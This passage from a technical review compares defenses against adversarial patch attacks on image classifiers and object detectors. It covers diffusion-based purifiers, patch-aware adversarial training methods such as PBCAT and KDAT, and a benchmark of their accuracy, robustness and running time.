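| DiffPAD | 94.1 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 2.45 |

Restricting the redrawing to one region recovers most of the clean accuracy that DiffPure loses. DiffPAD takes nine times as long as SAC and gains 6 points under one attack and 23 under the other. These gains may be overstated, because Fu and colleagues computed how to adjust the patch as if the defense returned the image unchanged. That is a crude approximation for a defense that cuts the patch out.

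DiffPAD lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and 1.7 for Swin-V2 on ordinary ImageNet images, including those the classifier gets wrong. DIFFender can cause a larger drop on detectors. In a reimplementation by Zheng and colleagues, it lowered average clean AP for people from 92.70% to 86.55%.

The loss also depends on the diffusion model's training data. Wei and colleagues tested DIFFender on 128 infrared images of pedestrians, all of whom YOLOv3 detected without a defense. With the original version of DIFFender, the detector missed 42.2% of them even though the images contained no patch. The diffusion model had been trained mostly on color photographs and tended to add colored areas to the infrared images. After the team added an "infrared" token learned from ten example images and tuned the prompts again, the clean miss rate was 7.0%, or about one pedestrian in 14. Under two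 infrared attacks, the miss rate fell from 84.4% to 14.8% and from 89.1% to 10.2%.

### Redrawing everything and keeping what agrees

*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) divides a 512-by-512 image into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells. A diffusion model redraws the white cells using the black ones as context, and vice versa, so that the redrawn cells form a completely new image. DisPatch measures how much each pixel's color changed, blurs these differences, and sorts the pixels into two groups with k-means clustering. It keeps the new version of the pixels that changed more and the original version of the rest.

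DisPatch's second stage, which restores the original pixels, improved detection in tests by Ma and colleagues. Under the patch of Thys and colleagues, YOLOv3's mAP was 0.853 on the completely redrawn images and 0.903 after the original pixels were restored. Under a natural-looking patch, the scores were 0.776 and 0.840.

On INRIA-Person, the defense raised average mAP for YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR from 0.686 to 0.893 under three hiding attacks. Clean mAP also rose, from 0.939 to 0.951, but average recall, which also depends on how accurately boxes are placed, fell from 0.718 to 0.705. As with Jedi, a good clean score on this dataset does not guarantee one on more varied scenes.

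Clustering always produces two groups, so DisPatch replaces some pixels in every image. In clean photographs these pixels are mostly at edges, and Ma and colleagues argue that replacing them is harmless because the new content resembles the old. That holds for edges, but if the model painted over a small object, the object would differ strongly from its replacement, and DisPatch would treat it as a patch and remove it.

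The effect of cell size supports this concern. Doubling the cell width lowered scores by up to about 5 points, which the developers attribute to some cells covering small objects completely. Halving the width gave the model too little context and lowered clean mAP by 6 to 10 points.

DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on an A100, of which redrawing accounts for 0.28. The detector's own time comes on top. The number of denoising steps determines almost all of this:

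| Denoising steps | Time per image (s) | Clean mAP, YOLOv3 | mAP under attack, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.934 | 0.903 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.929 | 0.896 |
| 30 | 1.95 | 0.934 | 0.899 |
| 50 | 3.16 | 0.934 | 0.901 |

Running DisPatch with ten times as many steps takes ten times as long and does not improve the final result. The extra steps sharpen parts of the redrawn image, such as a person's legs, but DisPatch keeps the original pixels in most of those places.

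Whether DisPatch's 0.32 seconds is worthwhile depends on the attack. NutNet, which adds only a few milliseconds, averaged 0.812 under the same hiding attacks, 8 points lower than DisPatch. The gap was smaller with real printed patches. In video of a person wearing one, the attack succeeded against YOLOv3 in 80% to 100% of frames without a defense, 23% to 27% with NutNet and 17% to 26% with DisPatch. The two defenses were practically equal, at 25.0% and 24.8%, against appearing attacks from the APRICOT photographs that targeted no particular class.

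Ma and colleagues also optimized patches to survive redrawing by adding a penalty for changes during redrawing to the attack's original objective. As with NutNet, these patches fooled the detector less than ordinary ones. Undefended YOLOv3 scored 0.761 against the mildest version, up from 0.498 against the ordinary patch. With DisPatch, the score stayed above 0.90 throughout. A more demanding test would optimize the patch directly against the detector's output on the repaired image.

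Ma and colleagues say the delay may be a problem for autonomous driving, and recommend DisPatch for recorded surveillance video and other work without a strict deadline.

### Purifiers with one or a few steps

Distillation can shorten the process by training a new network to go directly from a noisy image to the result that a slower diffusion model reaches over many steps. The purifier in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* does this in one step. It takes about 0.05 seconds at 256 by 256 pixels, 0.1 at 512 by 512 and 0.5 at 1,024 by 1,024, regardless of the noise level. It is faster partly because it works on a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels. Clean accuracy for ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images was 82.4%, compared with 80.8% for DiffPure.

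*DBLP* (2025) describes another distilled purifier, which takes 0.2 seconds per image. That is five images per second, which the paper calls real-time, but it doesn't include the time needed to run the classifier. The one-step purifier could process 20 small images per second, also excluding the classifier's time.

Both purifiers target faint noise over the whole image. Speed alone does not solve the problem Wei and colleagues found, which is that enough noise to remove a patch also destroys the scene. A fast model could be more useful inside a defense such as DisPatch, which does not need to redraw the image in high quality. When Ma and colleagues replaced DisPatch's diffusion model with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of an image, mAP for YOLOv3 fell by only 1% and average recall by 2%. A masked autoencoder does not need a series of denoising steps, so using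 one may be the more promising way to save time.

### Plausible content or a black rectangle

Once a defense has located the patch, painting it black takes almost no time. Jing and colleagues chose black for PAD because, they argued, the fill only has to eliminate the patch's influence if the mask is accurate. Drawing plausible content with a generative model requires extra passes, so it has to improve the result enough to justify them.

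Regenerating the masked areas often improves a classifier's accuracy. Wei and colleagues ran DIFFender with its restoration stage and then without it, setting the masked pixels to zero instead. Restoration raised Inception-v3's accuracy by 4 to 6 points under four attacks and Swin-S's by 1 to 4. It also raised clean accuracy by 5.1 points for both, because it repaired harmless areas that DIFFender had masked by mistake. *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal* (2023) reports a larger gain of 16% in top-3 accuracy on patched ImageNet images when a trained generator filled the masked areas.

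The benefit was smaller with DiffPAD. Redrawing the located square raised ConvNeXt's accuracy by 1.6 and 2.1 points under two attacks. It raised Swin-V2's accuracy by 0.9 points under one attack and lowered it by 0.7 under the other, so the average gain was about one point. Since the second round uses half of the forward passes, gaining that point takes more than a second per image.

The evidence is mixed on whether the choice of fill matters for detectors. Zheng and colleagues tried black, gray and inpainted fills with nine defenses and found that the choice had little effect overall. Black worked better than gray, and inpainting helped only some defenses. Ma and colleagues, however, found that painting DisPatch's masked areas gray lowered average mAP under attack from 0.893 to 0.834 and clean mAP by 2.5 to 2.9 points.

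The masks probably explain much of this disagreement. DisPatch masks some harmless content in every image, so a plain fill destroys useful detail. By contrast, a tight mask over a patch on someone's chest hides little that a detector needs, since the head and legs remain visible. One certified defense for segmentation, the task of labeling every pixel, deliberately masks large parts of each image. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) found that better inpainting models raised both the clean and certified accuracy of this defense.

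A plain fill can also make a detector report an object that isn't there. In some APRICOT photographs, Ma and colleagues saw Faster R-CNN and the detector SSD report objects where PAD had painted the patch black. But when Zheng and colleagues tested PAD with the same black fill on patches that imitate a person, AP for the nonexistent person was zero on all six detectors, so detectors apparently don't easily mistake a black rectangle for a pedestrian.

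## Can the cost be paid in training instead of at inference?

Retraining changes a detector's weights but not the computation it performs, so a retrained detector of the same design takes as long per frame as the original. The training run itself requires computation, and it can reduce clean accuracy. Both effects vary widely between methods, and detectors trained with the least computation have not shown much resistance to adaptive attacks.

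### The inner loop

Adversarial training on patches alternates between two optimizations. An inner loop holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts a patch to increase the model's error. An outer loop then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on images that contain the patch. Training thus looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over p of L(f(A(p, x); θ), y) ],

where f is the model, L its loss, A(p, x) the image x with patch p pasted in, y the correct output, and E the average over the training images.

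Each inner step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which computes how a change to each pixel would affect the loss. Ordinary training uses the same two passes for each weight update. With K inner steps, training therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation, plus the work of choosing where the patch goes.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained classifiers this way. They moved a gray rectangle around the image to find the most damaging position, then optimized its contents in 30 or 50 steps. A rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels has 21,875 possible positions in their face photographs, so a faster version used the gradient to shortlist 30 positions. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, each weight update in the faster version takes 40 to 60 times as long as an ordinary one. They retrained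 for five epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 30 for the original classifier, so by this estimate retraining took roughly 7 to 10 times as much computation as the original training.

On traffic signs, the faster version correctly classified about 85% of stop signs under a sticker attack, while the exhaustive search classified more than 90% correctly. Clean accuracy across all sign types fell from 98.7% to about 95%.

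The inner loop is longer for detectors because every object in the image may carry a patch. If an image contained ten people, and each needed 30 passes to search positions and 50 for optimization steps, a single weight update would require 800 passes.

One way around this is to optimize a few patches beforehand and paste them into the training images. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* does this with YOLOv10, putting a patch on about a quarter of the people in COCO. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to optimize on an Nvidia RTX 4090. Retraining barely reduced the detectors' clean AP for people, which was 0.59 before and 0.58 to 0.59 after.

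Another shortcut is "free" adversarial training, which updates the pixels and the weights together, using gradients from a single backward pass. It uses each batch of images several times in a row so that the attack can grow stronger between updates. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) compared it with a full inner loop of ten steps. The full loop took ten times as long and reached 32.4% AP under attack on PASCAL VOC, compared with 32.2% for free training.

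Training against faint noise over the whole image, rather than against patches, lowered clean accuracy much more. On COCO, Faster R-CNN's clean AP dropped from 62.2% to 49.3%. On the stricter AP scale, small objects lost 38% of their score and large ones lost 23%. On PASCAL VOC, using each batch four times instead of two lowered clean AP from 75.7% to 69.7% but raised AP under attack from 25.7% to 32.2%.

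The method also depends on a backbone, the part of the detector that extracts visual features, that has already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. This training takes three to four times as long as ordinary pretraining, but developers can download adversarially trained backbones for common networks like ResNet-50 instead of training their own.

### PBCAT

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined free training with patches. For each labeled object, it picks a random square near the center of the bounding box. The position has to vary, because a detector could otherwise learn to infer the box from the patch. PBCAT divides the square into 64 smaller ones and computes the average size of the gradient in each. It keeps the 32 with the largest averages, where changing the pixels affects the loss most. The backward pass that updates the weights also supplies these gradients, so the number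 of passes doesn't grow with the number of objects. PBCAT also adds noise to the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255.

The table shows AP in percent for Faster R-CNN under adaptive attacks. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns for clothing that covers most of the body, tested on synthetic images of a person. The middle row uses the method of Li, Chen and Hu.

| Training | Clean, INRIA-Person | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Clean, synthetic | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
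|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Whole-image noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Much of the benefit comes from the noise. When Li and colleagues trained on square patches alone, AP under the patch attack was 35.4%, slightly worse than with no defense. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8%, and selecting the small squares by gradient raised it to 77.6%. Selecting half of them at random gave only 59.0%. The benefit also varied between detectors. AP under the patch attack rose from 2.4% to 56.3% for DN-DETR, a transformer-based model, but only from 53.9% to 58.0% for FCOS, a single-stage detector.

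Li and colleagues describe PBCAT's loss of clean accuracy as slight, at 0.8 points on INRIA-Person. Losses of this kind show up less on that dataset, however. Training on whole-image noise lowered Faster R-CNN's clean accuracy by only 0.3 points there but by nearly 13 on COCO. Since PBCAT builds on the same method, it probably loses much more than 0.8 points on COCO.

Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight Nvidia 3090 GPUs (352 GPU-hours), compared with 34 hours for training with whole-image noise. Most of the difference came from selecting the squares on the CPU. A defense that instead adds 10 ms to every frame at inference uses 0.3 GPU-hours per hour of video at 30 frames per second. On similar hardware, it would use 352 GPU-hours in about seven weeks with one camera, or in 70 minutes with a thousand. For a large fleet, the training time matters far less than the clean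 accuracy.

### KDAT

*KDAT* (Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues, 2025) needs much less training and appears to improve clean accuracy. It uses a form of knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. Both networks start as copies of the same trained detector. The teacher stays fixed and processes clean images. The student processes the same images with and without patches and learns to match the teacher's results.

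The training loss is a weighted sum of four parts:

- the detector's ordinary loss, computed from the correct labels
- the difference between the two copies' internal features
- the difference between their class probabilities for the same areas of the image
- a difference specific to the architecture, such as the objectness scores in Faster R-CNN

Each part has separate weights for clean and patched images. For the internal features, it is

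B · ‖S(x) − T(x)‖ + A · average of ‖S(xⱼ) − T(mⱼ)‖,

where S and T are the student's and teacher's features, x is the clean image, xⱼ a patched copy, and mⱼ the same copy with the patch painted black. Comparing with the blackened copy teaches the student to ignore the patch instead of guessing what lies behind it. If the student does better than the teacher on a clean image, its own clean features become the target.

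The team trained on only 200 COCO images, with patches they had prepared beforehand. They used one attack, DPatch, for training and tested on all three attacks in the table. The table gives mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Time per image stayed at 34.4 ms for DETR and 43.1 ms for Faster R-CNN.

| Detector and attack | Clean, original | Clean, KDAT | Attacked, original | Attacked, KDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
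| DETR, DPatch | 0.589 | 0.613 | 0.352 | 0.501 |
| DETR, Google patch | 0.548 | 0.579 | 0.310 | 0.435 |
| DETR, masked PGD | 0.534 | 0.559 | 0.327 | 0.435 |
| Faster R-CNN, DPatch | 0.483 | 0.506 | 0.229 | 0.344 |
| Faster R-CNN, Google patch | 0.519 | 0.501 | 0.164 | 0.316 |
| Faster R-CNN, masked PGD | 0.496 | 0.520 | 0.223 | 0.343 |

The gains under attack are 11 to 15 points. According to the abstract, the clean gain is 2 to 4 points. This fits five of the six rows, but Faster R-CNN lost 1.8 points on the images for the Google patch. Clean mAP also fell on Superstore, from 0.969 to 0.956, possibly because the team had no clean versions of the patched training photographs and had to use blackened ones. On the photographs with printed patches, mAP rose from 0.568 to 0.788.

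Ordinary adversarial training in the same experiments lowered Faster R-CNN's clean mAP by 11 to 21 points. KDAT probably avoids such a loss because the student continues to train on clean images, guided by the original detector's output, and the fine-tuning is short and gentle. That doesn't explain why clean mAP rises. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues point to earlier findings that distilling a detector's features improves its clean performance. Removing any one of the loss's four parts reduced DETR's average clean gain from 2.7 points to between 1.3 and 1.6, so no single part accounts for the gain.

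The choice of test images may also contribute. The team kept only images on which the attack had fooled the original detector. That detector may have had low confidence on many of them even without a patch, so another version could do better on these images without being better on COCO as a whole. Adding a patch class, as Ad-YOLO does, raised DETR's clean mAP on the DPatch images to the same 0.613 without distillation.

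KDAT may also keep its clean accuracy because it changes the detector too little to stop an attacker who targets the retrained version. New patches optimized against the retrained detectors needed only 8% more steps to succeed on Faster R-CNN and about 10% more on DETR. KDAT's gains in the table come from attacks that had already worked on the original detector, whereas PBCAT's results come from patches optimized against the retrained one.

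### Ad-YOLO

The simplest change is to train the detector to recognize patches as a class of object. For each candidate box, YOLOv2 outputs five numbers for position, size and objectness, plus one probability per class. *Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) introduces Ad-YOLO, which adds a probability for the class "patch". With the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, the output grows from 25 numbers per box to 26, and the rest of the network keeps its structure. This adds negligible time per frame. Ad-YOLO leaves the patch in the image and is trained to detect the patch and the person behind it as two overlapping objects, so it also alerts the operator to the attack.

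Ad-YOLO had a clean mAP of 72.35% on PASCAL VOC, compared with 73.05% for YOLOv2, and a clean AP for people of 86.91% on INRIA-Person, compared with 88.13%. Under patches optimized separately against each detector, AP was 80.31% for Ad-YOLO and 33.93% for YOLOv2. Three rounds of ordinary adversarial training reached only 61.65%.

This attack may have been too weak a test of Ad-YOLO. It minimized the objectness score, which in Ad-YOLO can be high because the detector has recognized the patch. The optimization may therefore have worked partly to hide the patch instead of the person. Other teams later measured smaller gains under attack and larger losses in clean accuracy when they added a patch class to Faster R-CNN.

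Ji and colleagues say Ad-YOLO takes as much compute to train as an ordinary detector, which took four days on four Nvidia V100 GPUs, or 16 GPU-days. This figure excludes generating the patches used in training. To get a varied collection, they trained YOLOv2 and three adversarially trained successors, then ran five attacks on each, at one GPU-day per attack. Including Ad-YOLO itself, the total is about 100 GPU-days. Ad-YOLO therefore takes little extra compute to train only if a suitable collection of patches is already available.

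### New patches, new detectors and new sites

A retrained detector is most reliable against patches like those in its training data. Ad-YOLO's AP for people fell only from 79.70% to 77.82% on new people and new patches, but the same procedure had produced both the new patches and the training patches. Training on more varied patches can help. Zheng and colleagues assembled 94 types of patch and found that training on them improved existing defenses by 15.09 points of AP.

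Detectors can also lose protection they have gained. In one experiment in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches*, each round of training used only the three newest patches, and detectors from later rounds did worse against the previous round's patches than their predecessors had. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set solved this. The defender is still at a disadvantage, because an attacker can optimize a new patch in a few hours, while each response takes another 100 epochs of training on COCO.

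An operator must repeat the training for every detector in use and for any replacement. PBCAT training took 38 hours for FCOS and 48 for DN-DETR on the same eight GPUs. The PBCAT paper leaves out the YOLO detectors, which have custom backbones with no adversarially pretrained versions available. KDAT needs a new version of its fourth loss for each family of detectors, although it still works without that loss.

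Some cameras also need a detector trained for their particular view, and there may be few labeled images of that view. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 780 training images from a camera above a street. Adversarial fine-tuning was highly unstable with so little data and gave poor results. ARMOR instead pastes patches of random noise onto the cars, which requires no inner loop, and blackens everything outside the labeled boxes for part of the training. Training only on blackened backgrounds in the later stage caused many false detections, so the last phase mixes in the original images.

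Under an adaptive attack, YOLOv3's average confidence for the cars was 0.62 with ARMOR and 0.14 with ordinary fine-tuning. A stronger version of the attack reduced ARMOR's figure to 0.48, just below the usual detection threshold of 0.5. Confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.92 on clean images from the street camera, but from 0.95 to 0.65 on clean images with motion blur.

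## How do the defenses compare on the same detectors and images?

Developers of patch defenses choose their own detectors, attacks and test images, which makes their results hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defenses under common conditions in a benchmark published at ICCV 2025. The nine empirical defenses lowered AP for people by between 0 and 6.2 points on clean images. SAC and NAPGuard both lost almost no AP on these images but differed by 15 points under attack.

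### The test conditions

Zheng and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs of people at random from 288 INRIA-Person images and 2,693 COCO images. If they pooled the two sets before sampling, about nine in ten photographs came from COCO, where false alarms do more damage. They scored only the detection of people, so erasing a car or a traffic light doesn't lower a defense's score.

The team used 13 attack methods to make 94 patches and pasted each patch into 1,000 images, producing 94,000 images. Every person in an image wears the patch, and the attacker knows the detector but not the defense. Eight of the methods supplied a hiding patch for each of the 11 detectors. Six of those eight produce abstract patterns and the other two produce pictures of dogs, so the averages mostly describe abstract patches. Three of the six abstract methods are variants of T-SEA.

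The table shows AP for people, in percent, averaged over the 11 detectors. The lowest AP is the worst result across all combinations of detector and hiding attack.

| Defense | Clean AP | Mean AP under attack | Lowest AP under attack | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | – | 0 |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 | 71 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 | about 30,000 |
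| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 | 459 |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 | 832 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.69 | 63.12 | 26.59 | 62 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 | 44 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 | 3,419 |
| Z-mask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 6.43 | 417 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 | 12,240 |

SAC beats Jedi, DIFFender and Z-mask on clean AP, mean AP under attack and time. NAPGuard beats LGS on all three. None of the remaining five defenses is beaten on all three by any other defense. PAD is one of these five only because its mean AP under attack is 0.18 points higher than NAPGuard's, and it takes about 65 times as long as NAPGuard.

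Zheng and colleagues rate NutNet best overall because it has the highest mean AP under attack and is one of the fastest. NAPGuard is arguably better for a camera that rarely encounters patches, since it scores only 0.6 points lower than NutNet under attack and 3.3 points higher on clean images, though NutNet does better in the worst case. PAD's lowest score was on CenterNet, and it scored at least 53.67 on the other ten detectors.

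### Clean loss by detector

The averages conceal large differences between detectors. The table gives the clean AP each defense cost, in points. DDETR is a transformer-based detector.

| Detector | Undefended clean AP | PAD | NutNet | LGS | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 96.92 | 0.11 | 1.36 | 4.08 | 2.13 |
| YOLOv5 | 94.90 | 0.18 | 1.73 | 6.01 | 2.35 |
| YOLOv3 | 96.87 | 1.66 | 2.97 | 4.89 | 6.82 |
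| CenterNet | 92.10 | 0.33 | 4.66 | 9.94 | 6.84 |
| DDETR | 92.23 | 2.41 | 5.98 | 8.46 | 15.92 |
| YOLOv7 | 95.58 | 5.00 | 8.38 | 6.61 | 11.32 |

These four defenses edit the image without using the detector. NutNet therefore adds the same gray squares to a given photograph whichever detector follows, and its losses range from 1.36 to 8.38 points because the squares affect some detectors more than others. Its two smallest losses were on Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify each one. Newer detectors aren't necessarily less affected, since YOLOv7 lost far more than YOLOv3 or YOLOv5.

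YOLOv7 was also the hardest detector to attack, with a mean AP of 65.14 under attack without a defense. NutNet, the highest-scoring defense in the benchmark, lowered this to 63.66 and also reduced AP on images without a patch. NAPGuard raised the mean under attack to 77.74 with no loss on clean images. An operator who picks a defense from the benchmark averages could easily get the wrong one for the detector in use.

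### Defenses that rarely fire

SAC's clean AP equals the undefended score to the second decimal on all 11 detectors. The simplest explanation is that it almost never masks anything in an ordinary photograph. It also masks very little when the patch is unfamiliar, as the results for individual attacks show:

| Attack | Undefended | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 48.79 | 79.21 | 73.55 | 68.03 |
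| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 33.89 | 52.37 | 74.36 | 68.36 | 72.32 |
| TC-EGA, a repeating texture | 44.41 | 58.75 | 68.20 | 72.78 | 80.16 |
| GNAP, a dog | 73.48 | 73.47 | 81.26 | 83.15 | 80.50 |
| DM-NAP, a Pomeranian | 71.23 | 71.42 | 74.01 | 84.59 | 81.32 |

Against the two dog-picture patches, SAC changed AP by less than 0.2 points. Its masks had almost no overlap with the GNAP patch. Ad-YOLO, which, like SAC, is fast and loses almost no clean accuracy, raised AP by 2.0 and 0.9 points. Against GNAP, DIFFender lowered AP by 6.0 points compared with using no defense.

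Natural-looking patches also change which defense ranks first. PAD does best against both dog patches. NAPGuard was built for natural-looking patches, but it is strongest against T-SEA and gains only 2.8 points against DM-NAP. The dog patches are much weaker attacks, however, and leave an undefended detector with AP above 70. An attacker who uses one loses much of the attack's effect but gets a patch that most of these defenses handle badly.

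Fine detail, on which NAPGuard's design is based, does not seem to explain the difficulty. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in frequency content between the dog patches and the abstract patterns. They also computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images lie in the feature space of a neural network. Among patches optimized against Faster R-CNN, the FID between the T-SEA pattern and the patch of Thys and colleagues was 57, while the FIDs between the T-SEA pattern and the two dog patches were 149 and 155. A defense trained mainly on abstract patterns has therefore had few training examples similar to the dog patches.

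The TC-EGA texture for YOLOv2 is an exception that supports this explanation. It is abstract, but its distance from the T-SEA pattern is 163. It was also NAPGuard's worst case on YOLOv2, with an AP of 47.48 compared with 72.87 against T-SEA.

More varied training data improved the defenses against AdvCloak, a patch they had not been trained on. AdvCloak is a rectangular pattern from a project on clothing that hides its wearer. SAC's AP against it rose from 4.17 in its original form to 71.29 after retraining on the benchmark's patches, which did not include AdvCloak. NAPGuard improved from 52.21 to 73.16, but Ad-YOLO only from 18.29 to 22.36. When Zheng and colleagues instead retrained NAPGuard on the much smaller APRICOT collection, its AP against AdvCloak fell to 43.85.

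Their results for the retrained defenses include AP under attack but not clean AP. A network trained to erase pictures of dogs might also erase real dogs or patterned clothing, so the retraining that makes SAC useful may also lower its perfect clean score.

### Mask accuracy, patch shape and number

The benchmark suggests that how accurately a defense locates patches, which some developers use to rate defenses, is an unreliable measure of how well it stops attacks. NAPGuard's masks matched the patches best by a wide margin, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average. Against T-SEA, the overlap between mask and patch, as a share of their combined area, was 77% for NAPGuard and 18% for NutNet. NutNet still raised AP by 31 points, because a patch can stop working once a defense covers part of it.

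Patch size has a similar effect. The defenses located large patches more accurately than small ones, but AP was lower with large patches, probably because they hide more of the person.

A patch's pattern seems to matter more than its outline. NAPGuard, NutNet and PAD all did worst against the rectangular AdvCloak pattern, with AP of 52.21, 64.14 and 59.04. Changing the shape had less effect on NAPGuard, whose AP was 78.54 against a square patch, 75.49 against a round one and 74.09 against one shaped like a dog. Zheng and colleagues report that NAPGuard is weaker against irregular shapes because it marks patches with rectangular boxes, but their figures support this only weakly.

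Additional patches reduce AP only moderately. When the number of T-SEA patches rose from one to three, AP with NutNet, NAPGuard and PAD fell by about 4 to 5 points on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

### Appearing attacks

The benchmark also includes an appearing attack. Without a defense, AP for the nonexistent person was 35.43 on YOLOv2 and 23.36 on YOLOv3. NutNet, like PAD, reduced it to zero on all six detectors tested. NAPGuard left at most 1.04. SAC left 18.23 on YOLOv2 and 24.07 on YOLOv3, where AP was slightly higher than with no defense.

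Ad-YOLO raised the false score on five of the six detectors. Zheng and colleagues explain that Ad-YOLO can recognize people as well as patches. It classifies this patch as a person and therefore leaves it in the image.

Ma and colleagues got a different ranking. In their tests, PAD did well against hiding attacks but worse against appearing ones, while NutNet did the opposite. The benchmark has only one appearing patch in this test, made for YOLOv2 and aimed at the class "person". Ma and colleagues used photographs of printed patches with other targets, so the benchmark's perfect scores for PAD and NutNet may not hold for other appearing patches.

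### Adaptive attacks

The ranking changed again when Zheng and colleagues tested adaptive attacks. PAD lost little of its protection. NutNet, which did best against ordinary patches, was easier to bypass than DIFFender, which had the lowest mean AP in the main table. Z-mask and Jedi also remained relatively effective, because a patch that suppresses its strong activations or high entropy loses much of its effect on the detector.

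The attacks did not test every defense equally hard, though. For SAC, Z-mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, the team repeated the adaptive attacks that each defense's developers had designed. For Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, they added the defense's output to the attack's objective, so the optimization worked directly against the defense. They could not do this with PAD because they had no usable gradients through its segmentation model, SAM. Instead, they required the patch to resemble its surroundings, which attacks PAD only indirectly.

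A more determined attacker could compute gradients through SAM and replace PAD's yes-or-no masking decisions with smooth approximations. Zheng and colleagues attribute DIFFender's resistance to the random noise in the diffusion model, which makes each optimization step unreliable. This resistance has a similar weakness, because an attacker can average over several random runs and accept a slower attack. The tests show that PAD and DIFFender take more work to attack than SAC or LGS, but they don't establish whether PAD and DIFFender are also harder to defeat.

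### Printed patches and small figures

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 kinds of patch and took 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro, varying the lighting, angle and distance (3, 6 or 9 meters). The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 meters. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defenses. The defenses did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

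Most defenses that did well on pasted patches also did well on printed ones. The exception was PAD, which many of the other defenses overtook because it tended to remove the people along with the patches. This false-alarm problem was hard to predict from PAD's clean loss of 1.29 points in the main table. The test has 540 frames for 30 patches, or only 18 frames per patch, which is too few to rank defenses with similar scores.

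Defenses can also fail when people are far from the camera. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD and NAPGuard on five datasets. Both worked well on INRIA-Person but poorly on high-resolution images with small objects. On those images, PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and it sometimes blacked out buildings behind pedestrians. PAD reduced the attack's success rate by 3 to 6 points on three of the datasets and increased it by 5 and 12 points on the other two. The benchmark's images measure only 416 by 416 pixels, so people far from the camera are hard to recognize in them.

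### Why running times disagree

The running times are the least transferable part of the benchmark. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) reports 1.58 seconds per image for SAC and 7.98 for DIFFender, while the benchmark lists 0.044 and 12.24. DIFFender thus took five times as long as SAC in the paper's tests and 278 times as long in the benchmark's. Hardware alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because a faster computer should speed up both defenses.

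The benchmark's 832 ms for LGS probably reflects slow code. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), LGS, SAC and most of the other defenses took about 100 ms or less on average. Lin and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 9% for LGS, which would be less than 3 ms per frame for a detector that runs at 30 frames per second. LGS would then be the fastest defense in the main table, and NAPGuard would no longer beat it in every column.

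PAD's time per image ranges from a few seconds in the APEX tests to more than a minute in tests by Ma and colleagues. The implementation also affects speed. Zhu and colleagues rewrote PAD's mutual-information step to handle many windows in one batch, which made it 109 times as fast. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cut the corresponding step of their own defense from about 250 to 60 ms on a laptop by computing the mutual information locally.

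Even the faster, rewritten version of PAD is slow. In the robot tests, it added 2.15 seconds to each control decision, nearly five times NAPGuard's time in the benchmark.

Researchers also differ in what they time. Ma and colleagues exclude the detector's running time, while Zhu and colleagues time a whole control step. Given these differences, the gap between NutNet at 71 ms and DIFFender at 12 seconds is large enough to trust, but the order of SAC, Ad-YOLO and NutNet could easily change with different code.

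### Modified defenses and NutNet's clean loss

Some of the defenses in the benchmark differ from the published versions. Zheng and colleagues found that the smoothing in LGS did not remove patches that were already smooth, so they filled the suspicious regions completely. Filling should remove more of a patch but do more harm after a false alarm. They rebuilt DIFFender partly from its description because the published code was incomplete.

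The benchmark changed Ad-YOLO more than any other defense. It used Ad-YOLO only to find patches, which were then erased before a second detector ran. The second detector keeps its original weights, so clean accuracy drops by 0.01 points. Ji and colleagues measured a drop of 1.2 points on INRIA-Person when the retrained Ad-YOLO was the detector. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence of how much retraining lowers clean accuracy.

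The benchmark team ran NutNet using code from its developers, Lin and colleagues, but measured a much larger loss of clean accuracy than the developers had reported. Lin and colleagues reported a loss of 0.4%, while the benchmark's loss was 3.29 points, or 3.5% of the undefended score. The choice of detectors explains part of the gap. The benchmark's average loss was 2.3 points on the five detectors that both teams tested and 4.1 points on the other six.

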